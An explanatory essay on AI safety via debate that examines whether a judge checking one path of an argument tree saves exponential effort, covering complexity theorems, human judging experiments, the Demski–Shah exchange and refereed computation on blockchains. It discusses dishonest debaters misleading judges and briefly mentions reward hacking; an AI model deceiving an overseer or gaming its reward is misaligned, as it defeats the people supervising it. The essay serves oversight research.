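# Does checking one path of an AI debate save the judge exponential effort?

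## The debate game, its argument tree and the cost to the judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and that verdict serves as the reward for training the systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They argued that the reasons for a correct answer may form an exponentially large tree, but that a single path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, gives the judge evidence about the whole tree. How much work this saves the judge depends on what the judge would otherwise have to read.

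The need for some such economy is easy to see in the drafting of contracts, an example from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. A misplaced comma in a contract has cost companies millions of dollars, so every passage matters. But training a model to draft contracts takes a great many graded drafts, and nobody can pay lawyers to read each one from end to end. The judge need not be a person, either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the reward comes from a weaker language model that stays frozen while the debaters learn. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the task properly.)

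Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks one winner, following a simple instruction such as to favour whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. The debates are used to train the systems, which can then answer questions without debating. The hope that they will have learned honesty rests on the empirical claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

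Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped listening here would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right, until Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The game does not end when the judge feels they have heard enough, because another statement could still change their mind, as every statement did in this example.

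The debate leaves out much that a travel guide would cover, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer (though it is now February), and that Hawaii is warm and within the United States. Each debater gives only the best available reply to the last statement, and a debater who changes course loses. If Alice had answered Bob's proposal of Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, because she would have conceded that Bali is better than Alaska. Training should reward the right opening answer, so she should lose even though Hawaii may well be the best of the three destinations. If Alice knew about Hawaii, she should have opened with it.

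Even a debate of two statements can spare the judge many comparisons. Suppose there are a hundred possible destinations and the judge can reliably say which of any two is better. Finding the best one alone would take the judge 99 comparisons. In the debate, the judge makes only one. If Alice opens with anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can win only by opening with the best. The debaters have made the other 98 comparisons, and the judge's single comparison is evidence that Alice chose the best destination only if Bob would have found a better one had it existed.

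### The argument tree

Debate involves both a game tree and an argument tree. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players at OpenAI, distinguished them in an interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP. The game tree contains every reply that either debater could make at each point. The argument tree contains the claims that substantiate the top-level claim. The two are related, as Barnes said, but many branches of a game tree are poor moves that no good player would make. The branches of an argument tree support the answer, and a fault in one of them can be enough to undermine it.

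*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument tree exactly. Every claim above the bottom level splits into q subclaims, where q is the tree's width. The depth d is the number of levels below the top claim. The claims at the bottom level are called leaves, and the judge settles each one by answering a single question. A rule agreed in advance determines whether a claim stands, given the verdicts on its subclaims. The strictest rule requires every subclaim to stand, while a looser one requires only a majority. A path runs from the top claim down to one leaf, with one claim at each level.

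Bob's case for Bali, with q = 3 and d = 2, might look like this:

- Bali is the right destination for this trip.
  - The traveller can get into the country.
    - Expedited passport service takes two weeks.
    - The flight leaves in more than two weeks.
    - The traveller can get a visa on arrival.
  - The traveller can afford it.
    - The return flight costs less than $1,200.
    - A decent room costs less than $60 a night.
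    - The traveller has $3,000 to spend.
  - The weather will suit.
    - Bali is hot in February.
    - The rain there usually comes in short bursts.
    - The traveller cares more about heat than about rain.

This tree has thirteen claims, nine of them leaves. If Alice disputes the traveller's entry and then, beneath it, the two weeks for a passport, the path has three claims and the judge has one fact to look up. If Bob was right about that fact, the judge also has some reason to trust the eight undiscussed leaves, assuming Alice attacked the weakest point she could find.

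With nine leaves this hardly matters, since anyone could read them all. But a tree of the same width has 59,049 leaves and a path of 11 claims at depth 10, and about 3.5 billion leaves and a path of 21 claims at depth 20. These path lengths leave out the neighbouring claims that the debaters passed over. The number of leaves grows exponentially with depth, because each further level triples it. The path therefore grows logarithmically with the number of leaves, gaining one claim each time the leaves triple.

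Two other terms come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded in the same way, however long the computation takes. Finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example. A machine can work through the possible games one after another, reusing the same memory, though this might take longer than anyone could wait. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players.

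### What judging costs

Theorists usually measure the judge's effort in queries, but they define a query differently. Li and colleagues count whole questions put to a human. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the single bits that a judge inspects in the debate transcript or the input, and shows that for a very broad class of problems this number needs to grow only logarithmically with the size of the input. Neither count measures time, because one query might be checking a bit against a simple logical rule, which takes a moment, or deciding whether a contract clause is fair, which could take an afternoon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate partly allows for this by tracking the judge's running time as well as the number of queries, and letting that time grow with the length of each question.

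Experimenters tend to measure a debate by its amount of text, because they can cap it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns and told them to stay within 100 words a turn, so a debate comes to about 600 words at most. The judge's time is the closest measure of what an overseer actually spends. In *Writeup*, an account of 2019 experiments at OpenAI in which people played the debaters, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues gave the judge ten minutes to read a debate and decide.

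The target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time within that ten-minute limit. A short judging time means very little without an accuracy figure, since a judge who tosses a coin between two answers takes almost no time and is right half the time. In the team's earlier, loosely structured debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not get reliable results.

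In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, with help from people who had. In some sessions, two debaters argued for opposite answers. In the others, called consultancies, the judge talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies, and they also led to more accurate judgments. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

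The same researchers also counted effort in the judge's score. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue. Someone who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. Judges of human debates did slightly better, averaging −0.89. Judges who listened to a single human adviser averaged −1.24, and those who watched two copies of the language model GPT-4 debate averaged −1.20, so on average both groups would have scored higher by giving each answer 50% without hearing anyone. They picked the right answer in 74% and 78% of cases respectively, but confident mistakes lower a logarithmic score sharply, and the extra rounds lowered it further. The researchers chose the 0.05 penalty themselves, and a different penalty would change the averages.

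Saving effort can also cause the judge's errors. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other.

In the theoretical work, accuracy is part of the definition. The number of bits given in the 2026 query paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is the number at which an honest debater can force the correct verdict against any opponent. This definition requires perfect accuracy and assumes perfect debaters.

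### Three baselines for a saving

The saving is exponential relative to reading the whole tree. Li and colleagues say this would take q<sup>d</sup> queries, one for every leaf, so for the tree of width 3 and depth 20 the judge would answer 3.5 billion questions. The ratio between the tree and the path is arithmetically correct, but no human overseer would ever attempt to answer that many questions, so the effort counted as saved is effort nobody would have spent.

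A more realistic alternative is to read one argument written out in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program. One AI system writes the changes and another reviews them. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library that it says behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use does not match it. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

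Without the back-and-forth, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That document could be very long, so checking one version number instead would save the judge a lot of work. Whether the saving is exponential depends on how much the author must spell out. An author who knows the reader leaves out whatever the reader will accept anyway, which may make the document far smaller than the full argument tree. At the other extreme, Barnes and colleagues at first planned to compare debates with a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. If that explanation is short, the debate can easily take longer to read.

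Finally, the judge can answer unaided. This takes almost no effort, so a debate can't save any here and can only improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues asked people which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development was true, once before they read a debate and once after. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read up to 600 words. Among people who dealt with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate readers started lower and had more room to improve, so comparing the changes in accuracy probably overstates debate's advantage somewhat. Their final accuracy was still higher than that of the single-adviser group, but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

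## The argument for an exponential saving

Irving and colleagues argue that debates can be short because they are unbranched. Most long arguments are long because they cover many subarguments, each with subarguments of its own, whereas debaters follow only one at each level. Other arguments look long because they form a chain in which every step uses the result of the step before. To shorten these, one debater states what the chain has established by its midpoint, the other says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this with the disputed half. Ten rounds reduce a chain of 1,000 steps to a single step.

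An opponent chose the path, so it can be evidence about claims that are not on it. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can infer that the winner is probably the better player. This inference works only if both players tried to win and were good enough to exploit each other's mistakes.

The saving also depends on letting a debater win by refuting a single point. In competitive debating, teams are penalized for leaving any of their opponents' arguments unanswered. In an AI debate, Alice can ignore nine of Bob's ten points and win by refuting the tenth. Without this rule, the debaters would have to cover every branch, and the debate would be as long as the tree. Judges may find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, a judge may still believe the moving one after Alice shows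 that the weak one is misleading. The rule also needs to change when an argument adds up many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

As Beth Barnes said on AXRP (2021), running a debate once would still give little reason to trust its answer, because the benefit comes from training.

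### Why alternating moves reach PSPACE

To work out what debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and answers "true" or "false". Without a debate, H can settle only the questions that a fast algorithm can answer directly, a class called P. If Alice may make one statement, x, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H answers 'true'?" These questions form the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find, such as a large sudoku.

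If Bob may reply with a statement y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for all y, H accepts". Choosing a holiday has this form, since the question is whether there is a destination that no alternative beats. Each further statement adds another "there is" for Alice or "for all" for Bob. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

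Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper shows that perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is the direction that matters for oversight. The two-sentence proof uses the textbook result that every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula of alternating "there is" and "for all". Alice and Bob take turns choosing values for the formula's variables. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does.

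In their 2026 query paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch a proof of the textbook result that also uses halving. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>m</sup> different states. If it finishes, it never repeats a state, so it runs for at most about 2<sup>m</sup> steps. With 100 bits, that could be about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. In each round, one debater states what the memory contains at the midpoint of the disputed part of the run, and the other picks which half to dispute next. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it.

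The mathematics is much older than the proposal for AI debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on prover-estimator debate, trace it to 1981 work by Chandra and others on arguments between opponents with unlimited computing power.

The theorem allows a different judge for each problem, so a debate about Go gets a judge that knows the rules of Go and can count the score. But people who want to supervise an AI system have to work with the judges they have.

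### Counting primes in ten rounds

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to some large number. The judge can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but there are too many to test them all. In a small version of the problem, there are 172 primes up to 1,024, of which 97 are at most 512 and 75 are larger.

Suppose Alice says there are 173. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 173. If 173 is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue.

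| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 97 + 76 = 173 | 97 and 75 | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 38 + 38 = 76 | 38 and 37 | 769–1,024 |
| 3 | 769–1,024 | 19 + 19 = 38 | 19 and 18 | 897–1,024 |
| 4 | 897–1,024 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 8 and 10 | 897–960 |
| 5 | 897–960 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 and 5 | 897–928 |
| 6 | 897–928 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 and 1 | 897–912 |
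| 7 | 897–912 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 and 2 | 897–904 |
| 8 | 897–904 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 and 0 | 897–900 |
| 9 | 897–900 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 and 0 | 899–900 |
| 10 | 899–900 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 and 0 | 899 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 899 is prime. But 899 is 29 × 31, so she loses. The judge has done ten additions and one primality test, instead of 1,024 tests. For the primes up to 2<sup>100</sup>, the judge would need 100 additions and one test.

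If Alice opens with 172 and divides it truthfully, Bob can't win, because every path he chooses ends at a number she has classified correctly. If she instead divides it into 96 and 76, the total is still right but both halves are wrong, so Bob can dispute either one and win.

Bob has to choose correctly ten times. If he had disputed the numbers up to 512 in the first round, Alice could have defended her true count of 97 to the end and won with a false total. To avoid this, he needs to know how many primes are in each half. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2<sup>n</sup> takes roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>15</sup> when n is 100. The debaters still have to do this work, even though the judge doesn't.

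### What the saving is exponential in

The same kind of count works for argument trees in general. A tree of width q = 5 and depth d = 6 has 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 leaves. At each level, the judge needs to see all five subclaims to tell whether they would establish the claim above them if they were true. The judge therefore reads 30 subclaims plus the top claim, and decides one leaf. For width q and depth d, the tree has q<sup>d</sup> leaves and the judge reads about q × d claims.

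The saving is exponential in depth, and width matters much less. If the depth doubles to 12, the tree has about 244 million leaves and the judge reads 60 claims. If the width doubles to 10 instead, the judge also reads 60 claims, but the tree has a million leaves. A tree with a single level of 15,625 subclaims saves no reading if the judge has to see every one. Sometimes the judge doesn't need to see them all, as in the choice among a hundred destinations, where one comparison was enough.

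If the alternative is a written argument of N steps, debate reduces it to about log<sub>2</sub> N rounds, so a million steps become about twenty rounds. This is the same exponential saving in different terms, since N is 2 raised to the power log<sub>2</sub> N.

### Five premises

The argument works if all of the following are true:

1. The correct answer rests on an argument tree whose leaves the judge can decide.
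2. Whenever a dishonest debater's argument contains a false subclaim, the honest debater finds it.
3. The judge can check each step from a set of subclaims to the claim they support.
4. The judge can decide the leaf from what is on the path.
5. The amount the judge has to read at each level stays small.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater finds every flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this assumption too strong. There may be flaws that neither debater can find. A deeper tree makes the saving larger, but it also gives Bob more chances to make a mistake and lose a debate he should win. Suppose that only one subclaim at each level is false and that Bob picks it 99% of the time. He gets through six levels without a mistake in about 94% of debates, but through 100 levels in only 37%.

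Checking each step may not be enough when chance is involved. Irving and colleagues consider a simulation in which every step includes some random noise. A dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. Bob then has no bad step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance would restore the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game. They are also unsure how well debate handles questions that require weighing several lines of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts combine by addition, but it may not work in general.

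The judge may also reject a sound step. Since a debate covers only one path, Bob may rely on something that he and Alice both accept but the judge does not. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a false opening statement that the judge agrees with could survive a good refutation. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to people who prove better at judging.

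Whether the judge can decide the leaf from the path alone depends on context, meaning everything the judge needs beyond the leaf's own words. Keeping the reading short at each level can also be hard. To dispute the average of a large data set, the debaters would divide it into smaller and smaller subsets, and the judge would have to understand which subset they meant. "The numbers from 897 to 912" is easy to describe, but half the patients in a medical study may be much harder.

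### Can debate do without the tree?

The premise that a tree exists is a form of factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into pieces small enough to settle separately. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski tried to defend debate without relying on this hypothesis.

In the comments, another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can find the right breakdown unaided. The weak version says only that there is a tree in which a person can verify every leaf, and can verify every higher claim given true answers to the questions below it. Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters are supposed to find the tree.

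If there is such a tree, an honest debater who speaks first will always win a debate of unlimited length. She gives her answer and the subclaims that support it. Her opponent must either dispute one of them or concede, and every dispute brings the debate one level closer to a leaf, which the judge will decide in her favour. Real debates have a length limit, so the tree must also be shallow enough to fit. Shah presumes that not every question has a tree within a given depth.

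The tree must also have an end. Demski shows why with a dishonest debater who claims that 2 + 2 = 5. The debater argues that 2 + 3 = 6, and since 3 is one more than 2, the sum of 2 and 2 must be one less than 6. When challenged on 2 + 3 = 6, the debater can defend it in the same way with 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever. Every step is valid, and the judge never reaches a leaf to decide. The honest debater can defeat this only by making the opponent attack the honest tree, which does end. If the rules don't force this, Shah suggests following both debaters' arguments in parallel, which doubles the work.

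Demski's own proposal instead assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", and that a bad defeater has a defeater too. A defeater is an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with a proposal or an argument. The judge assesses each statement on its merits as it arrives. A debater who gives an apparently decisive defeater gains one point, and the debater it is used against loses two.

In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second concedes, leaving both with a total of −1.

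This version of debate corrects a judge's mistakes, but it only handles problems in NP. Demski imagines a judge who is choosing a delivery route. The judge could check each route's length but approves any route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful". An opponent can point out the error, and the judge can then do the check. The full answer was short enough to check from the start, so debate doesn't save the judge from reading an exponentially large tree.

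To reach PSPACE, the judge has to trust claims that nobody disputes, and Demski doubts that this is reasonable. When Bob wins the prime-counting debate, the judge knows that Alice made a false claim, because 899 is not prime. But if Alice had opened with 172 and won, the judge would have tested one number and accepted her counts for the other 1,023 because Bob did not dispute them. Accepting them is reasonable if Bob would have disputed a false count. Early in training he often wouldn't, and Demski does not want judges to treat answers as honest while many of them are not.

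A commenter who had worked on the then-current debate rules replied that a judge without this trust would need an exponential number of debates to get a good answer. A few false claims can ruin a whole tree. For example, if each leaf independently has a one in a thousand chance of being false, a tree of 15,625 leaves has no false leaves about once in six million times. Demski answered that the proposal covered only problems with short explanations, and that the same kind of argument did not seem to work for exponentially long ones. He suggested building up to harder problems gradually, by training debaters until the judge can trust them on short explanations, then freezing them and letting the judge consult them in the next round of training.

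Shah had also argued that Demski's assumption about defeaters implies that a tree exists after all, made up of the answer, the best objection to it, the best objection to that, and so on. Demski replied by asking what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The answer may be fish, but no argument of any length could establish it, even if there were no good objections to "fish". Shah withdrew the claim. Demski conceded that his scoring rule helps only under odd assumptions, which make debate look hopeless anyway.

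They also agreed that, with or without a tree, sufficiently clever debaters have no reason to prefer honesty if every argument, even a good one, has a convincing objection. Demski would not assume that good arguments have no such objections, and hoped only that misleading objections would be harder to find.

Demski's proposal is a useful defence of debate on weaker assumptions, but it gives up the exponential saving. That saving still requires a tree and a judge who can trust its undisputed parts.

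### How far the theory carries over to people

Another commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* described a typical street debate about whether the universe needs a creator. One side asks who created God, the other answers that God has always existed, and the first asks why the universe can't have always existed. Both sides have plenty of short lines that sound true. The commenter concluded that debate at this level can't reliably find the truth, even on questions he considered easy.

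Shah has defended debate against comparisons of this kind, arguing that exponentially large trees would be tremendously bigger than any argument between people, who have far less time and can explain far less. People who disagree also tend to want each other to understand their positions, and the case for debate does not require this. At two subclaims per claim, a tree 99 levels deep has about 10<sup>30</sup> claims, and a path through it has 100. No street debate has nearly that much reasoning behind it. This difference is a good reason not to treat street debates as a test of the method, but it is not evidence that judges would do better with the larger trees.

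Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". The results model a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem gives them hope that the limits will come from what the models can learn rather than from the judge's ability to supervise them. Shah similarly reads the theorem as a guide to how far debate could extend a person's abilities, and doubts that anyone thinks it proves debate safe on messier questions.

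## Disputes about computations, where one step can be checked alone

The case for an exponential saving is strongest when the debaters disagree about the result of a computation. Each step follows a fixed rule, so a judge can redo one step without knowing what the other steps are for. In their 2026 query paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how few bits a judge has to inspect in such a dispute. By then, computer scientists had built systems that settle disagreements about real programs in a similar way.

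### Pointing to one error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. One debater argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and both write in bits. The judge can use the bits already inspected to choose the next one. A question's Debate Query Complexity (DQC) is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to always decide correctly, provided the debater with the right answer plays perfectly. Only the bits that the judge inspects count, so the transcript can be as long as the debaters like.

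Any computation of this kind can take the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose Alice argues that the circuit's final output is 0. In error pointing, she writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge checks that gate alone. If Alice broke its rule, Bob wins, and otherwise she does. If she wrote 1 for the final output, Bob can simply point to that and win. (The paper's own name for this is "cross-examination", which Barnes and colleagues had used for a different procedure.)

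For example, a committee passes a motion if the chair and at least two of its four members vote for it. A circuit of eight gates can compute the result. Members 1 and 3 and the chair vote yes, members 2 and 4 vote no, and Alice claims that the motion fails.

| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member 1 AND member 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Member 3 AND member 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Member 1 OR member 2 | 1 | 1 |
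| 4 | Member 3 OR member 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Gate 3 AND gate 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Gate 1 OR gate 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Gate 5 OR gate 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Gate 7 AND the chair | 1 | 0 |

Three of Alice's values are false, but only gate 5 breaks its rule. Her values for gates 7 and 8 follow correctly from the mistake at gate 5, so Bob would lose if he pointed to either of them. He names gate 5, which takes three bits because there are eight gates to choose from. The judge reads six bits in total, the three that name the gate and Alice's values for gate 5 and its inputs, gates 3 and 4. Both inputs are 1 and the output is 0, which is wrong for an AND gate, so Bob wins.

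With only five votes, the judge could have inspected one bit fewer by reading the whole input. The saving appears as the circuit grows. Naming one of s gates takes log<sub>2</sub> s bits, so the judge inspects log<sub>2</sub> s + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2<sup>20</sup> gates, or about a million, that is 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds only one more. Alice has to write a million values and Bob has to check them, but his task is easier than in the prime-counting game, where a single wrong choice among ten could lose him the debate, because here he needs to find only one broken rule.

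The judge doesn't read the path from the final output to the faulty gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a game in which the debaters follow a path. The path starts at the output gate, which Alice says is 0 and Bob says is 1. At an AND gate, Alice names an input that she says is 0, since one such input is enough to make the gate 0. At an OR gate, Bob names an input that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge reads.

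For the committee's motion, the debaters would go from gate 8 through gates 7, 5 and 3 to member 1's vote. The judge would read four choices and one vote, or five bits, which is slightly better than error pointing. But the number of bits the judge reads in this game grows with the circuit's depth. If a million gates form 1,024 levels, the judge may need to read 1,025 bits, against 23 for error pointing. In error pointing, the judge can skip the path because everyone agreed beforehand that one broken gate loses Alice the debate, regardless of how it affects the final answer.

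### How much a judge can decide with so few bits

The main theorem of the query paper extends this saving to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. It shows that the questions a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because it also gives the computer a "cheat sheet" of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

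One half of the proof starts from the 2018 theorem that every PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. That judge may have to read the whole debate and do a long calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hand this calculation to the debaters. When the original debate ends, Alice writes out, gate by gate, a circuit that calculates the judge's verdict, and Bob names a faulty gate. If the circuit has n<sup>3</sup> gates, the new judge inspects 3 log<sub>2</sub> n + 3 bits. Repeating this with the new judge saves nothing more.

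The other half shows that a judge who reads so few bits can't decide any problem outside the class. A judge who inspects a × log<sub>2</sub> n bits, for some fixed number a, can look at fewer than n<sup>a</sup> different places across all possible debates. The debaters can leave out the rounds that this judge would never look at, so the debate has polynomial length. The cheat sheet is then a table, also of polynomial length, that lists where the judge looks next after every possible sequence of bits.

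Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only about 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". That seems too low as a general figure. In their own construction, the judge reads about 43 bits if the circuit for the judge's verdict has n<sup>2</sup> gates and about 63 if it has n<sup>3</sup>, though both numbers are still tiny next to a million.

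Twenty bits is the minimum for a question whose answer can depend on every bit of a million-bit input, such as whether it contains an odd number of 1s. After each bit, the judge has at most two places to look next, depending on whether the bit was 0 or 1, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> possible places to look in all. These must include every bit of the input, or the judge would sometimes miss a change that reverses the answer. So for an input of n bits, ℓ has to be at least log<sub>2</sub> n.

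A judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, could save at most three of those bits. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take two inputs that differ at one position and have opposite answers. Both inputs can produce the same transcript if each debater plays as they would on the input where they are right. A judge who never looks at that position can't tell the inputs apart, so they get one of them wrong. With fewer than log<sub>2</sub> n − 3 bits, a judge following any fixed plan misses at least 7/8 of the positions and is therefore wrong on at least 7/16 of these inputs. Choosing among such plans at random can't bring the average error below 7/16, which is more than the third allowed.

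It is also hard to show that any particular problem needs much more than the minimum. If someone proved that a problem in NP required log<sub>2</sub> n + 6 bits, the formula for error pointing would imply that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for any explicit problem is about 5n, so the proof would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

### Refereeing two computers

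Error pointing requires Alice to write out the whole computation where the judge can see it, which is impractical for a program that runs for a trillion steps. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, avoided this requirement for cloud computing. A client with a weak computer gives the same program to several servers and wants the right result even if only one of them is honest. When two servers disagree, the client acts as referee. The researchers built a working prototype, Quin, for ordinary Windows programs.

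To find the step where the servers diverge, the referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation, much as in the proof about PSPACE. In *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014), both servers report the state at each midpoint, and the referee compares the reports to see which half contains the divergence. The search ends at a step where the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. Such a step must exist because the servers started in the same state and finished in different ones. For a program of 2<sup>40</sup> steps, or about 1.1 trillion, the search takes 40 rounds. The referee then runs the step it found.

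The honest server only has to report what its program did, so it doesn't need to argue well. An AI debater would have to work out for itself which of the opponent's claims to dispute.

Van den Hooff and colleagues use a toy program to show what the referee needs for the final step. The function H(x) adds 1 to x, G(x) is twice H(2x), and F(x) is G(x) + H(x), so F(5) = 28. Their system records each function call and each returned result, which makes eight entries for F(5). Suppose two servers agree on the first four entries, the last of which is H(10) = 11, but one then reports G(5) = 22 and the other 24. The client, acting as referee, calculates G(5) from the agreed value of H(10) and gets 22. It needs the earlier entries for G(5) and H(10), but it doesn't have to run H again or know how F will use the result.

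### Checking one memory cell

The state of a program includes everything in its memory, which can take up gigabytes, so the servers send the referee a hash of the state instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. With a good one, nobody can in practice find two different pieces of data that give the same string. So if two servers send the same hash, the referee can assume that their states match.

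To run the disputed step, the referee also needs the contents of the memory cells that the step uses. The servers make this possible by calculating the hash as a Merkle tree, also called a hash tree. They hash each cell, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash, called the root, remains.

Suppose the disputed step reads cell 5 of an eight-cell memory. A server sends the contents of cell 5 and three hashes, which cover cell 6, cells 7 and 8 together, and cells 1 to 4 together. The referee hashes cell 5, then hashes the result together with the hash of cell 6. It repeats this with the hash for cells 7 and 8, and then with the hash for cells 1 to 4. The final hash should match the root that both servers have already accepted. A server could pass off a false value for cell 5 only by finding other data that led to the same root.

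Each doubling of the memory adds one hash. A memory of 2<sup>30</sup> cells needs 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte at 32 bytes each, while the memory itself takes up over 8 gigabytes with 8-byte cells. If the step writes a new value to a cell, the referee calculates the new root from that value in the same way and compares it with the root the servers claimed. One machine instruction needs only a few such reads and writes. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) state in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* that the referee's effort grows with the logarithm of the number of steps plus the logarithm of the amount of memory.

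They tested an extended version of this method on a program that calculated the electricity bills of 100 households in 10,248,000,888 instructions. One honest computer faced 300 that were programmed to cheat, some by changing a household's readings just after the program had checked the signature on them. The honest computer won, and refereeing took hardly any computing power.

The method reduces the referee's computing but takes longer than the original calculation. A single match took about eight minutes and the whole tournament 128 minutes, while the calculation itself took 109 seconds. Still, the baseline here is more realistic than reading a whole argument tree, because people do run computations of ten billion instructions.

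### Disputes over money and neural networks

This kind of refereeing is used most on blockchains. On Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs programs, every participating computer repeats every calculation, which makes calculations expensive. Services called rollups do the work elsewhere and post only the results, which others can challenge. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) describes the system used by the rollup Optimism, in which the two sides of a dispute search for the first instruction on which they disagree. The blockchain then runs only that instruction, using a 400-line interpreter. According to *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025), a dispute over a run of about 2<sup>21</sup> instructions takes 21 moves per player. Each player's total time is limited, as with a chess clock, typically to one week.

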